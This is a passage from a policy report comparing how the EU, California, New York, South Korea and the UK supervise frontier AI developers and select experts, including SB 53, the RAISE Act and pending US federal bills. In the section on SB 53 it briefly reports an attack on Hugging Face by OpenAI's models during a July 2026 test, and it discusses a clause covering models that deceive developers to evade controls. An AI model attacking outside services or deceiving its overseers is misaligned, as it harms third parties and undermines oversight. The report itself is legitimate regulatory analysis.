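| Recipients | More than 30 companies, unnamed | Named by Virkkunen in October |
| Date | Known from a providers' lawyer | October, according to Bloomberg; not confirmed |
| Questions | Subjects only | Subjects only |
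| Replies | Nothing published | Received by December; content secret |

Almost all of this comes from interviews, press briefings and companies' lawyers. The Commission has not published the letters or a list of their recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says the Commission withheld the list on the grounds that these were only simple requests for information.

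One reason not to name the companies that receive requests is that customers and investors might take a request as an accusation, although it isn't one. Yet the Commission has often named the platforms it questions under the Digital Services Act, beginning with X in 2023, and published the subjects of its questions. It has also now named OpenAI and Anthropic, so an inquiry can evidently proceed after its recipient is named. The remaining companies are unnamed, so a downstream provider can look for its supplier's training summary but cannot find out whether the supplier ignored the AI Office's questions.

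The replies probably contain details of security weaknesses and of how companies test their models, which the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect. The date of an incident report is much less sensitive, and OpenAI's compliance with the reporting duty depends largely on it. The Commission could release the date without revealing anything about how the incident happened, and OpenAI could also publish it.

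## 2025 to 2026: how other governments supervise model developers and choose experts

In the EU, providers give their safety documents to the AI Office, and the public sees little of them. California requires the largest developers to publish theirs, but its authorities have far less power than the AI Office to question what the companies write. New York has a similar law with a stronger supervisor. South Korea has paused most of its fines, and the United Kingdom tests models only with the companies' consent.

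### California's expert group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on advanced AI models. That month he asked three people to report on how California should govern the technology: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions no open call or selection criteria. All 23 authors came from the three leaders' own institutions, more than half of them from Stanford.

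Several people who worked on the California report also worked on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Anka Reuel, who also helped write it, were vice-chairs for the code. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who also worked on the code, reviewed the California draft. The two governments selected experts very differently but turned to four of the same people within a year, which suggests that the field was small.

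The report lists its authors' institutions "for identification purposes only" and states that the authors did not speak for them. Its table of contents lists no section on financial interests. It introduces Li as co-director of a Stanford institute, but she had also co-founded World Labs, an AI company, in 2024. Applicants for the EU's scientific panel had to declare such ties, and anyone employed by a model provider was ineligible. The California group had less need for strict rules because it only gave advice, which legislators could ignore, whereas the EU panel can issue qualified alerts.

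The group was fairly open about its consultation. It published a draft in March 2025, named 24 outside reviewers and received more than 60 responses through a public form. Academia, industry and civil society each submitted at least a quarter of the responses. The final report of 17 June lists the changes to each chapter and summarises the criticisms without naming who made them. Readers therefore can't tell, for instance, who persuaded the group to become more critical of thresholds based on computation.

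### What the legislature took from the report

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended "trust but verify", in which companies publish more about their models and outsiders can check what they publish. They also wanted whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Newsom signed SB 53, which cites the group's work, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

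The legislature followed the experts' advice on whistleblowers and incidents but only partly on which companies to cover. The experts had advised against relying on training computation alone and against general measures of company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. SB 53 uses both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from them however capable its model was.

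The legislature did accept the advice to keep the thresholds under review. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

The law falls furthest short of the report on outside evaluation. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the extent of their involvement in assessing each new model. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used no third parties.

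### What SB 53 requires and how California enforces it

A large frontier developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
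- It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, by suing the company for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, although several violations could add up. The law does not let the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services test a model, order it off the market or demand documents beyond the required reports, so officials have few ways to check a company's summary if they doubt it.

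The state can, however, penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Under the EU's code of practice, breaking a commitment is not in itself an infringement. But the company writes the framework, and more precise promises are easier to break, so a company that wanted to limit its legal risk would keep its promises vague.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models, because its duties can begin with training and the reports on internal use do not depend on a release. But it defines an incident much more narrowly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a test in July 2026. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but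 only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These provisions would not cover an engineer in San Francisco who used the European AI Office's whistleblower tool, because the AI Office is not one of those recipients.

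The public can read the frameworks and the model reports. A company may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports, the summaries on internal use and the whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. In the EU, by contrast, someone requesting a similar file can argue that an overriding public interest requires its disclosure. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents.

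SB 53 also sets out a different way of choosing advisers. It provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster. A member of the governor's administration would appoint eight members, one house of the legislature would choose three from trade unions, and the other would choose three from public interest groups. The consortium has no role in supervising companies and depends on funding in the state budget. Still, no single office controls all the appointments, which addresses the complaint MEPs made about the code chairs in 2024.

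### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers as SB 53 and copies much of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

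The Act differs from California's law mainly in who supervises developers. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can write regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements. New York can therefore require more information without passing another law if companies' reports prove too thin. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

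The deadline for reporting an incident is also shorter. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay the report by delaying its own conclusion.

Large developers must file a statement every two years naming anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. For privately held developers, the statement also covers owners from the previous five years. These statements could help a supervisor notice that an evaluator and a developer share an owner, one of the ties the Commission must consider when appointing evaluators.

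The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office itself can impose only $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a company that fails to file or correct its ownership statement. Like California's, the office will publish little about individual incidents. From January 2028, it must send anonymised reports to the governor and the legislature. Wiley's summary describes no panel of outside experts, so the office will probably have to hire its own specialists or consult others informally. A financial regulator knows how to inspect a company's risk controls but has little experience testing AI models.

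### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT applies, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI in sensitive uses, transparency about AI-generated content, and safety duties for the most powerful systems (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a system counts as high-performance if its training took at least 10^26 operations, and its operator may then need a risk management plan and measures to protect users. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a powerful system in a sensitive use must meet both sets of duties.

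The ministry has stronger formal powers than either American state. It can investigate and, according to the US International Trade Administration, order a company to suspend or correct a practice. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Park (2026). A large developer could treat that as a minor cost, so the system relies on companies feeling obliged to obey orders or wanting good relations with the government.

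The ministry has deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The EU also had a first year of duties without fines, but the AI Act fixed the end date, while South Korea's ministry can decide when to begin investigations and fines.

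The Ministry of Science and ICT took its draft of the detailed rules to the National AI Strategy Committee in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a public comment period from 12 November to 22 December. The committee was originally called the National AI Committee, and IAPP interprets the new name as a shift from oversight to economic growth. The name alone is weak evidence, but the long deferral of fines also suggests this shift. The EU's scientific panel has a narrower role than the committee.

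### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It does not license or fine developers, and it depends on them for access to unreleased models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let it and its American counterpart test versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and the two institutes published reports on both models.

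Bommasani and colleagues suggested that this kind of testing could help policymakers decide which evaluations to trust. It has advantages over the Commission's formal procedure, because a company may show more to a body that cannot punish it, and the testers can start before release. But the company can limit the testers' time and access, or refuse the next test. An institute that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

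The institute employs its specialists directly, so they can work on a model for weeks without following the procedures that the EU's part-time panel must follow. The nearest EU equivalent is ENISA's testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The U.S. federal proposals of autumn 2026 differ on who should evaluate models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in a House committee, would make the very largest developers hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), evaluators would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and expert panels would advise the department on licences. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem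 and the developer had ignored its advice. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let evaluators register without a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's objection that such evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A third proposal, by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would have a government AI Safety Board evaluate risks, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

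Bullock's objection also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, because the developer would still choose its evaluator. However, the threat of losing its licence would discourage the evaluator from favouring the developer. In the EU, the Commission appoints the evaluators, so they have no need to please the company they test.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override the central parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, names both state laws as targets. In return, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, at first for up to 45 days. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Anthropic has said it will rewrite its draft's wording on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe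 models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also let the government block models and override state laws.

### The systems side by side

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026, but mostly deferred | No binding rules |
| How the supervisor gets information | Formal requests and access to models | Set reports | Set reports, which the new office can extend | Investigations | Companies' cooperation |
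| Strongest measure | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Lawsuit for a penalty | Lawsuit for a penalty | Order to suspend or correct | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | None |
| Expert advice | Panel of 60, chosen through an open call | Group invited by the governor; finished in 2025 | No panel in the law firm's summary | National AI Strategy Committee | The institute's own staff |
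| What the public can read | Summaries of training content; panel members' declarations | Safety frameworks and model reports | Safety frameworks and model reports | Little about individual systems | Some test results |

The differences in the size of fines, the power to restrict a model and what companies must publish come from the laws themselves. An EU citizen who wants to know how OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks can read the framework that California requires, and the AI Act lets the Commission check whether it is accurate. The two laws partly make up for each other's weaknesses, as long as Congress does not override California's.

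Other differences depend on decisions that officials or companies could reverse without any change in the law. South Korea's ministry could end its deferral, and a British or American company could stop cooperating with the UK institute. The EU's lead is smaller in practice than it appears in the table, because by early December 2026 the Commission had only sent requests for information.

Governments also chose experts more by practice than by law. No law set out how Newsom should pick the experts who wrote the California report, and the AI Office had similar freedom in choosing the code chairs. In both cases the public learned the experts' names and posts but not their financial interests. The EU began to publish declarations of interests only when a binding regulation required it for the scientific panel.
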